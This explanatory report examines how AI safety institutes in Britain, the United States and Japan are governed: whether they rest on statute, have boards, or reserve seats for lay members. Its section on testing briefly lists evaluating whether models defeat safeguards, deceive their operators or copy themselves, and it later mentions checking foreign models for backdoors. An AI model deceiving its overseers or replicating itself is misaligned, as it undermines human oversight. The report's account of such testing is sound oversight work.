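# How AI safety institutes are governed, and whether a statute would give them boards with lay members

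## What AI safety institutes are, and four questions about how they are governed

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. The British and American governments each announced one in November 2023, and Japan opened its own in February 2024. Other countries followed, and in November 2024 the institutes held the first meeting of an international network. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides Britain with an institute.

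Several institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute (AISI) changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, although its parent agency's website still lists a recent model assessment under the initials CAISI. Japan's institute (J-AISI) has kept "safety" in its name.

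AI safety institutes are small. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists about 30 staff at J-AISI itself, 60 at CAISI and 200 at AISI.

### Testing, research and advice

Much of an institute's work starts with a model that the public cannot use yet. The developer gives the institute's researchers access, and they test whether the model could help an amateur break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, whether its safeguards hold when somebody tries to defeat them, and whether it will deceive the people running it or make copies of itself. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, listed all of these as test subjects, along with slower harms such as biased output and damage to democracy.

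The researchers give their findings to the developer, which can then fix weak safeguards, and they keep testing after the model launches, according to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

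None of AISI's tests has a pass mark. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that AISI would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

Some of the research is about testing itself. AISI built Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which the American institute and several others now use. AISI also compares models. In one study it found that on cyber tasks the best recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. J-AISI has published guides for companies, including one on red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), and in September 2025 it released a free testing tool based on them.

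AISI also advises ministers. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could come to exceed people's ability to oversee them. It stressed how uncertain this was. The decision about how to respond belonged to Burnham. The next day he read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs and announced four principles for AI safety. The MP Liam Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

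### Access by permission

Developers have given the institutes access to their models voluntarily. In 2023 the leading companies pledged early access to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that preceded AISI, and the department planned to seek the same for AISI. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, by the AI Security Institute, describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, and by May 2026 it had them with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Permission matters less once a developer publishes a model's files. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released it in this way in June 2026.

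AISI can lose access to new models quickly. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times story that Anthropic launched its Claude Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI for testing, although it had given similar American organisations access. AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had given no reason when the article appeared, and a government spokesperson pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who describe this second episode, note that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model and that only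 legislation could change that.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's own.

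A regulator sets rules and enforces them, often by inspection or audit, so it does not depend on goodwill in this way. A licensing body decides who may do something at all, as when a medicines authority keeps a drug off the market. Companies have to obey both. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no such authority, and it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The American center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise refers to voluntary standards and voluntary agreements in its official description of the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The European Commission, by contrast, is in charge of the law on AI as well as technical work.

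Some people who want a stronger AISI still don't want it to be a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that regulatory duties would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. The Commons committee wants legal powers of access to models, but says that a government that answers to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. If that division of responsibilities lasts, an institute's board would oversee what the institute tests and how well it does so, but would not decide which models go on sale.

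### Boards, advisers and lay people

Some people want members of the public to share in overseeing AI, and a public body that sees new models before their release is an obvious place to start. British policy has so far given the public a smaller role. AISI's founding paper treats public input as a research topic, for example by building platforms that gather people's views on how to train a model. Under Burnham's principles, developers would keep governments and the public informed about risks, while independent experts checked the developers' work. To share in oversight, members of the public would need seats on a board as well as information. The British, American and Japanese institutes are each part of a larger public body, and none appears to have a governing board of its own.

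A *directorate* is a division of a government department and has no separate legal existence. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is an example. It described itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which it was part of before it moved to the Cabinet Office.

An *arm's-length body* works with some independence from ministers, who still answer for it in Parliament. The British government's guidance page *Public bodies* lists three types, which differ in how independent they are. An executive agency, such as the Met Office, runs its own administration but remains legally part of its department. A non-departmental public body, such as the Environment Agency, lies outside any department. A non-ministerial department, such as the Food Standards Agency, is a department in its own right but has no minister of its own. The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to become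 an arm's-length body, a term that on its own could mean any of the three.

*Statutory footing* means a basis in an Act of the legislature. The British Museum has had one since 1753. An Act may give an institute any combination of a name, duties, powers, money and a separate legal existence, though people often use the phrase as if it described a single thing.

A *governing board* takes or approves a body's main decisions and answers for them. GB Energy, the British state's energy company, has a board of industry leaders led by a former chief executive of Siemens UK, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. An *advisory committee* gives advice that the body or the minister may ignore. Titles do not reliably show whether an organisation has a governing board. According to its website, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has an "advisory board" of national security and machine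 learning figures, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and has had a chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. AISI's advisory board is an advisory committee in the sense used here, and an organisation can have a chair without having a governing board.

A *non-executive member* sits on a body's board without being on its staff, but may still come from the industry. The chair of ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, is one. In September 2026 the ARIA chair, Matt Clifford, took a role at Anthropic while intending to stay on. In her House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, the chair of another Commons committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the minister what safeguards were in place.

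A *lay member* of a body is someone chosen because they do not belong to the profession or industry it deals with. For example, the Canadian committees that assess new drugs have each had two lay members alongside their technical members.

A lay member differs from an outside expert such as Bengio, who does not work for AISI but advises it because he knows the field. A lay member also differs from a representative of an interest group. A trade union or a patients' charity sends its representative to make its case, and can complain if they fail to. Nobody sends a lay member, which raises the question of whom they speak for. In *(Re)defining legitimacy in Canadian drug assessment policy?*, researchers put that question to members of the Canadian committees. Several technical members doubted that two people could represent such a wide range of interests. One still thought lay members were legitimate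 because they had lived with illness, either their own or a loved one's.

Another reason for wanting lay members, apart from representation, is that they may have no stake in the outcome. One interviewee in *Young people's views about the purpose and composition of research ethics committees* expected scientists to have a vested interest in whether research went ahead, and wanted some committee members with no particular interest either way. The same argument applies to AI safety, where many of the experts have worked for the companies being tested.

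*Whose voices?*, a paper on public involvement in planning health services, describes a difficulty with the lay role. Officials expect lay people to be ordinary enough to understand their community and skilled enough to take part effectively in meetings, which Learmonth and colleagues, quoted in the paper, called a "Catch-22". Training helps lay people contribute, but it can also turn them into quasi-professionals who side with the managers.

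### The four questions

Whether a member of the public could have a guaranteed part in governing an institute comes down to this:

1. Does the institute rest on an Act?
2. Is it a separate legal body?
3. Does a board govern it?
4. Must some of the seats go to lay people?

The Act matters because only the legislature can repeal it, while a minister can usually reorganise a directorate by administrative decision. A separate legal body can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. A board puts a group of people between the minister and the director. The word "must" matters in the last question because a rule that merely permits lay members leaves the choice to whoever makes the appointments.

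A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. According to the government's *Executive Agencies Guidance*, a British executive agency is sometimes based on legislation but still has no legal personality separate from its department. A separate legal body can also exist without a board, because the law can make a single office-holder a legal body, as it does with the Children's Commissioner for England. GB Energy has a board, but its outside members are industry leaders rather than lay people.

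An institute without its own Act can still be a separate legal body, because ministers can create one by registering a company. An executive agency can have a non-executive chair even though it is legally part of its department.

Suppose the parliament of an invented country, Northland, passes an AI Testing Act. The Act creates an institute as a separate legal body, with ten years of funding, a duty to test every advanced model on sale in the country and a right to demand access from developers. The minister appoints a director, who makes the decisions and reports to the minister. Northland's institute is stronger than AISI in almost every respect. But the Act creates no board on which a lay person, such as a bus driver, could sit and have a say in how the institute works.

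Southland's institute has a nine-member board that approves the budget and the testing plan and can dismiss the director. Its Act requires every member to have substantial experience in computer science, security or the technology business. The minister picks four professors, three executives and two former intelligence officials. None of them works for the institute, so all nine are non-executive members, and they may well be conscientious and hard to pressure. But if the bus driver applied, the experience rule would require the minister to refuse. If Southland's parliament deleted that rule, the minister could appoint the bus driver, but could also appoint a fifth professor instead.

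## The UK institute: a directorate inside a government department

AISI has no Act like Northland's and no board like Southland's. Rishi Sunak's government created it in 2023, Keir Starmer's government renamed it in 2025, and Andy Burnham's government announced its move to another department in 2026, all without an Act of Parliament.

### From taskforce to institute

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that they told him AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security. He said the pace had surprised even them.

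The UK government announced a taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, and Ian Hogarth became its chair in June. The taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then employed one researcher on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers, some of whom had come from DeepMind and Microsoft, had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI.

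The taskforce followed the same rules as the rest of DSIT, although Hogarth called it "a start-up inside government". The permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, was responsible for the taskforce's spending. Ministers answered for it in Parliament, and the Treasury applied its usual controls.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on the day the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the founding paper. The research team became the core of the institute, while the taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with DSIT's policy staff. DSIT promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money, but no law held later ministers to that promise.

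Starmer's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute in February 2025. He reported the change to Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), which informs MPs and peers but does not require a vote. AISI remained a directorate of DSIT.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and broke up DSIT almost at once. News of the plan came out on 21 July, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) placed AISI, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Most of DSIT's other work went to the business and culture departments.

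The fact sheet also announced an AI Taskforce to drive the government's AI strategy. This is a new group, not a revival of the similarly named 2023 taskforce.

It is unclear whether AISI's transfer is complete. In early September three ministers sent Parliament a breakdown of where DSIT's work would go. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new office that combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. A few policy areas had not yet been assigned, and some staff were waiting to hear where they would work. Later that month the Cabinet Office announced AISI's new vice-chair.

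Yet at the end of November AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT, in the footer of the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Most likely, nobody had updated the website. But the government does not appear to have announced that the transfer is finished, so some of the staff or budget may not have moved yet.

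Burnham did not need an Act to order the move. Starmer had used the same method a year earlier, when he told the Commons in *Machinery of Government* (2025) that responsibility for the government's own cyber security would pass from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, "effective immediately". Burnham's changes moved that responsibility again, to the culture department.

MPs can ask questions about such a change, but usually only after it has happened. The Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) records that six witnesses gave evidence on 15 September, eight weeks after the news broke.

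A body that is partly separate from a department can still be absorbed into one. The government decided to absorb the UK Space Agency, an executive agency, into DSIT, and it ceased to exist as an agency on 31 March 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is established in legislation. When DSIT broke up, the culture secretary took over responsibility for the office, but it stayed outside any department. An Act for AISI might work the same way. Prime ministers could still change which minister was responsible for it, but they could not merge it into a department without going back to Parliament.

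Reorganisations also cost money and drive staff away. The Institute for Government pointed out that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of its own creation. According to Raconteur, the think tank puts the upfront cost of a new department at £15 million or more, and the cost of lost productivity far higher. Raconteur also reported Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. AISI is especially vulnerable to such departures because its researchers could earn more at the companies whose models they test.

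### Who decides what

DSIT (2026) set out its chain of command in an accounting officer system statement on 14 July 2026, a week before the break-up. The permanent secretary, Emran Mian, was the department's principal accounting officer, which made him personally answerable to Parliament for spending DSIT's money properly and getting good value. He delegated authority to directors general, who delegated it to directors and deputy directors. The Cabinet Office also has a permanent secretary, so AISI's place in the chain there is presumably much the same.

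Mian described a different arrangement for DSIT's arm's-length bodies. Each had a board or an executive responsible for running it, unless it only gave advice, and every non-departmental public body had an independent board. His list of arm's-length bodies did not include AISI. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) called two parts of the department functionally independent, the Government Office for Science and a committee that advises on regulation. AISI was not one of them.

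DSIT had a departmental board with some non-executive members, but that board covered a group of organisations. AISI's budget was about 0.4% of the £15.5 billion the group spent in 2025–26.

Ministers decide what AISI is for. In a 2025 letter he placed in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, Kyle described telling the institute what to test and launching a new team inside it. That year, ministers also decided which risks it would not cover. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British companies that test AI become trusted providers, which they note would take a political decision to widen its remit. The minister for AI is now Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet and holds a joint post in the prime minister's office and the business department.

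The directors run the institute. DSIT planned in 2023 to appoint a chief executive, but AISI's leaders since then have generally had the title of director. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's private office for domestic affairs, was director of the taskforce. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was director when he wrote *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026. He and a second director, Nate Burnikell, signed the letter of 29 November to Burnham.

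A dispute in September 2026 shows whom Parliament holds responsible for AISI. Liam Byrne's committee had asked in July to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. AISI took almost two months to respond, then proposed a date when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. He copied in Narayan, the minister responsible, but not Hogarth, AISI's chair.

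The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its funding at £66 million a financial year. DSIT's research and development budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30 included £240 million for the institute, an average of £60 million a year, though the two figures may not cover the same spending. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, about half of its total. A year after it opened, it had just over 30 technical researchers. AISI says it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and it has raised more than £15 million for research grants.

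### A chair, a vice-chair and an advisory board

In most organisations a chair leads a board, so AISI's chair and vice-chair could be a sign that it has one.

Hogarth has been chair since the taskforce began. In 2023 he reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* gives three fixed terms, the last of which ended on 9 December 2025. DSIT last updated that list in February 2025, and AISI's website still named him as chair in June 2026, so ministers have presumably extended his appointment.

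Two details of Hogarth's appointment are weak evidence that AISI has a board. DSIT applied the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies to him, but it required its appointees in general to declare their interests under that code. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions that involved companies in which he had a financial interest. This suggests that he has some part in AISI's decisions, though he settled his conflicts of interest with the permanent secretary rather than with fellow board members.

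Hogarth's conflicts of interest were considerable. He had invested in Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, and in three other AI companies within the taskforce's remit. He sold his shares in Anthropic and two of the others at a price fixed as of June 2023, so that he would not profit from events after his appointment. He arranged not to gain personally from the fourth company, Stability AI. He also promised not to share inside information with his other businesses.

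The vice-chair, Jade Leung, was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) describes her new work as strategic advice. The announcement gives her no power over AISI's budget or staff and does not mention a board. She also advises the new AI Taskforce on security and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

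In this part of government, someone can hold the title of chair without governing an organisation. In December 2025 a DSIT minister listed people whom ministers had appointed directly (Murray, 2025, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). One was Yoshua Bengio, appointed for 26 days a year as chair of the International AI Safety Report, where he leads the writing of the report.

AISI does have, or has had, an external advisory board, which it inherited from the taskforce. In September 2023 the taskforce named seven members:

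| Member | Position in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor of computer science in Montreal |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Centre, formerly at OpenAI |
| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ |
| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | GP and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
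| Matt Clifford | Chair of ARIA and vice-chair of the advisory board |

The taskforce did not describe any of them as a lay member. Collins, Keast-Butler and van Someren were officials of the government they were advising. Stokes-Lampard came closest to one, since she worked in neither AI nor national security, and the taskforce wanted someone who could speak about the use of AI "on the frontlines of society". But it chose her for her knowledge of medicine and her experience of leading doctors, so she was an expert from another field rather than an ordinary member of the public, such as a patient.

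The taskforce did not publicly give the board any decisions to make. DSIT's founding paper said only that the board "will now advise" the institute. About a year later, in a progress report from the AI Security Institute, Hogarth thanked the board's members for their support. In June 2026 AISI's website still mentioned an advisory board, but named only Bengio. Neither AISI nor its parent departments appear to have published the board's terms of reference, minutes or full current membership, so it is unclear how active the board is, if at all.

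Other parts of the government publish much more about their AI advisers. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* explains the panel's purpose and names its chair and 14 outside members, including a trade union official and the founder of the parenting website Mumsnet. The Ministry of Defence publishes terms of reference, a membership list and minutes for its panel on AI ethics. It also states that the panel cannot take decisions and is not a formal board. AISI may have reason to keep some advice secret, but it could still publish a page like the Ministry of Defence's.

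Hogarth and Leung seem to be senior individuals who advise and represent AISI, without a governing board. The directors, not the chair, signed the letter to Burnham, and when MPs wanted to complain, they wrote to a director and a minister. AISI could still have an unpublished board.

### The case for a directorate

The most obvious advantage of this structure is speed. The taskforce recruited its first team within eleven weeks, and DSIT turned the taskforce into an institute in a day. Drafting and passing a bill would have taken far longer, and in 2023 nobody knew exactly what the new body should do. The founding paper allowed AISI to adjust its activities as the field changed, whereas an Act with a detailed list of functions might have needed amending. The AI Security Institute still presents its structure on its website as a way to work like a start-up within government.

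DSIT also argued in 2023 that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's instructions for a chemical weapon would work, somebody has to know what would work. A directorate can bring in people from the intelligence agencies, as AISI did with Beaumont. This is a good argument for a public body with security-cleared staff, but a weaker one for a directorate, because Parliament could create such a body by Act.

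AISI has had unusually good access to prime ministers. For a time Leung worked for the institute while advising the prime minister, and Burnham took up the directors' letter within a day. Carter, a commentator interviewed by SC Media UK, expected the move to the Cabinet Office to give AISI more direct influence over decisions across government. A body outside Whitehall could also write to the prime minister, but its leaders would be less likely to have worked in Downing Street or to know whom to call.

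The last advantage is hiring. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than companies. They cite an article by the Civil Service Commission, which oversees civil service recruitment, on support for urgent and specialist hiring. Being part of the government may also attract some recruits, since the work offers early access to models and a chance to influence policy. But a separate public body could offer much of this, and might be freer to set its own pay.

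The drawback is that AISI's staff answer to the ministers whose policies they inform. Suppose AISI found that a popular model was easy to turn against its users, in the same month that ministers announced a plan to use it in every job centre. Its researchers would have to report this to the people with most reason not to want to hear it. The move to the Cabinet Office has made this problem worse, because the Cabinet Office now leads on getting civil servants to use AI. In 2023 DSIT promised tests "independent of commercial pressures", but it did not promise that they would be independent of ministers.

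The letter of 29 November is evidence that AISI's leaders can still deliver unwelcome news. Fischer-Nielsen (2026) wrote in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* that it caused surprise around the world, and that Burnham's government had until then been more lenient on AI than the rest of Europe. The prime minister's office published the letter as correspondence from the AI Security Institute (2026). But a different prime minister could have kept it private, and the public has no way of knowing whether AISI has sent other warnings that ministers chose not to publish.

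A board would not remove this problem if ministers chose its members, as they choose the chair and non-executives of Ofcom, the communications regulator. But a minister who wanted a test dropped would have to persuade several people, some of whom would not depend on the government for their careers.

### AISI's answers to the four questions

1. **Does it rest on an Act?** No. Ministers created, renamed and moved it by announcement, though there are proposals to give it an Act.
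2. **Is it a separate legal body?** No. It is part of a government department.
3. **Does a board govern it?** Apparently not. Its directors answer to senior officials and ministers, and the only board it is known to have had was advisory.
4. **Must some seats go to lay people?** No. There are no governing seats to reserve, and none of the seven advisers named in 2023 was chosen as a lay member.

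## The US institute: a center inside a standards agency

CAISI's parent agency is NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. NIST has its legal basis in a 1901 Act of Congress, so a president could not lawfully abolish it alone, whereas Andy Burnham could break up AISI's parent department without an Act of Parliament. Congress has never passed an Act for CAISI itself, and two administrations have between them created it, renamed it twice and changed its mission without one.

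### From safety institute to standards center

Joe Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. NIST would lead it, and a consortium of outside organisations was a core element of the plan, according to ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023). (ANSI is a private non-profit body that coordinates American standards.)

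In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that Donald Trump's administration was considering a new name that kept the word "safety". On 3 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that they would no longer limit innovators.

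Lutnick made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign rivals' models for hidden backdoors and political influence, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

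Much of the work stayed the same. A source who had seen an early draft of the announcement told Axios that it left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". CAISI remained part of NIST, still depended on voluntary agreements with developers, and still had no statute of its own.

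But its priorities did shift. In March 2026 CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, briefed one of NIST's advisory committees on five focus areas. The slides (NIST, 2026) list them as spreading AI through the American economy, winning acceptance for American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Safety is not named in any of the five, although secure deployment partly overlaps with it.

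The center got its third name, which ends in "Super Intelligence", after an executive order (a president's instruction to federal agencies) of 29 September 2026. NASA is also changing its communications because of the order, according to an updated NASA page, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). This time NIST hardly changed the center's mission, keeping the 2025 list of tasks and mostly just replacing "AI" with "SI".

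### The chain of command

The U.S. Code (2010) allows the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to take "all actions necessary and appropriate" for NIST's purposes. This power presumably let the department set up an AI institute without asking Congress for a new law.

Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code (*Commerce and Trade*), NIST's director supervises everything NIST does and reports directly to the Commerce Secretary. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the Secretary appoints the rest of NIST's staff. So the formal chain runs from CAISI's director to NIST's director, then to the Secretary and the president, with a single official at each step.

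CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. In April the department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead it. The White House had him removed four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His replacement, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term and then at the research non-profit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned in July after three months.

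Responsibility then fell to NIST's director, Arvind Raman, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation only two weeks earlier, and he came from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering. In November he was still also serving as CAISI's acting director, so one person held two posts in the chain of command.

The White House has also been working around the formal chain of command. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes both facts to the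 news site The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

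The center has no legal independence, although the article calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. It also has little practical independence, because its reporting line can change by request.

### Money and staff

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the ABC News article. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times that. Transformer's figure for CAISI is higher because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI is spending over two years. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to write the center into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

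The Japanese institute counted 60 staff at CAISI and 200 at AISI in 2026, which fits Transformer's estimate that AISI has more than three times as many people. CAISI's small team has a strong reputation. In mid-2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, one of the seven advisers that the British taskforce named in 2023. Some staff have left since then.

To compete with AI companies on pay, NIST can hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules, for as much as the vice-president's salary. The 15 places are for all of NIST, not just CAISI, and the power expires in August 2027.

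### NIST's Visiting Committee

CAISI does not appear to have a board or an advisory committee of its own. NIST has several advisory committees. One listed in its *Request for Nominations for Members to Serve* is called the "Board of Overseers", but it advises on a national award for quality in business.

The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology reviews more of NIST's work than any other committee. It began by inspecting the laboratory once a year and reporting on its scientific work and the condition of its equipment. Congress rewrote its job in 1988, and it now reviews and makes recommendations on NIST's general policy, organisation, budget and programmes, according to the U.S. Code's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology* (2024).

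In June 2026 the committee spent two hours in closed session with NIST's leaders on current and future budgets, organisation and priorities, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. A governing board would decide these matters, but the committee can only make recommendations. When Lutnick recast the AI Safety Institute, NIST (2025) told the committee in a slide that presented the change as his plan, made under Trump's direction, and contained no request for the committee's approval.

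The law on membership has several parts:

- NIST's director appoints at least nine members, and most of them must come from American industry.
- Members must be "eminent" in fields such as business, research, engineering, labour, education or the environment.
- The director must choose them "solely on the basis of established records of distinguished service".
- None may be a federal employee, and together they must represent a cross-section of traditional and new industries.

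The law also calls for the director to consider names put forward by scientific academies, professional societies, business associations and labour associations. It does not mention consumer groups or the general public, though its phrase "other appropriate organizations" could include them.

None of the committee's seats is a lay seat, and a bus driver would have little chance of being appointed. A former bus driver who had become a famous union leader might qualify as an eminent figure in labour, which is one of the listed fields. The director could also appoint people who know nothing about AI, such as a steel executive, but would choose them for their standing in their own industry, not for being outsiders to the AI industry.

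The committee still has some independence. Its members serve three-year terms and elect their own chair, and it reports every year to the Secretary, who passes the report to Congress. NIST's *VCAT 2027-2029 Meeting Schedule* lists meetings until October 2029. If a member of the public got a seat, they could bring concerns about CAISI to Congress. But the committee would also have to cover NIST's other work, from cyber security to measurement standards, and the law calls for the annual report to identify research that could help American industry compete.

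### The consortium

The consortium that NIST launched alongside the AI Safety Institute brought together more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "Safety Institute" from the title, and invited new members. The consortium now puts more weight on innovation and getting people to use AI.

The consortium is a research partnership and neither governs CAISI nor advises it as a committee would. Its members work in six task groups on subjects such as measuring a model's abilities, documenting datasets and testing for chemical and biological dangers. One group writes "zero drafts", early versions of technical standards that private standards bodies can develop. This work could affect how companies test AI for years, so members have some influence, but they have no vote on CAISI's budget or on which models it tests.

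Members of the public cannot join the consortium because membership is limited to organisations that are legal entities and can contribute expertise, products, data or models, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. Each organisation must sign a research agreement that names every individual who will take part, even informally. A consumer charity could apply if it had something technical to offer, and its staff would work on the charity's behalf.

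The new agreement also limits what members can say publicly about the consortium to one approved paragraph, and requires them to send NIST any opinion article for clearance before it appears. These rules may make sense for a research project, where a company might otherwise advertise its membership as a government endorsement, but they would be a poor fit for a lay member, who is there partly to tell the public when something is wrong.

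### The National AI Advisory Committee

The National AI Advisory Committee's current status is uncertain. Congress provided for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, with a broader remit that includes American competitiveness, the AI workforce, and accountability and legal rights. It advises the president and the office that coordinates federal AI work, rather than CAISI. NIST provides its administrative support.

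The Commerce Department initially appointed 27 members to the National AI Advisory Committee, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. They were all experts. In January 2025 the committee approved a draft list of ten priorities for Trump's second term, FedScoop reported.

It is unclear whether the committee is still active. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, which NIST updated in July 2026, lists no upcoming meetings or members and directs requests for the current membership to email. NIST is still accepting nominations, so the committee does not seem to have closed, though it may be idle.

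People may nominate themselves, but a nomination letter has to describe the candidate's "field of eminence", and NIST describes the members as leaders with expertise relevant to AI. Some may come from non-profits and civil society. A civil rights lawyer who had spent ten years working on facial recognition would be a strong candidate, but someone the police had wrongly arrested because of it probably would not be, unless they had also become an expert.

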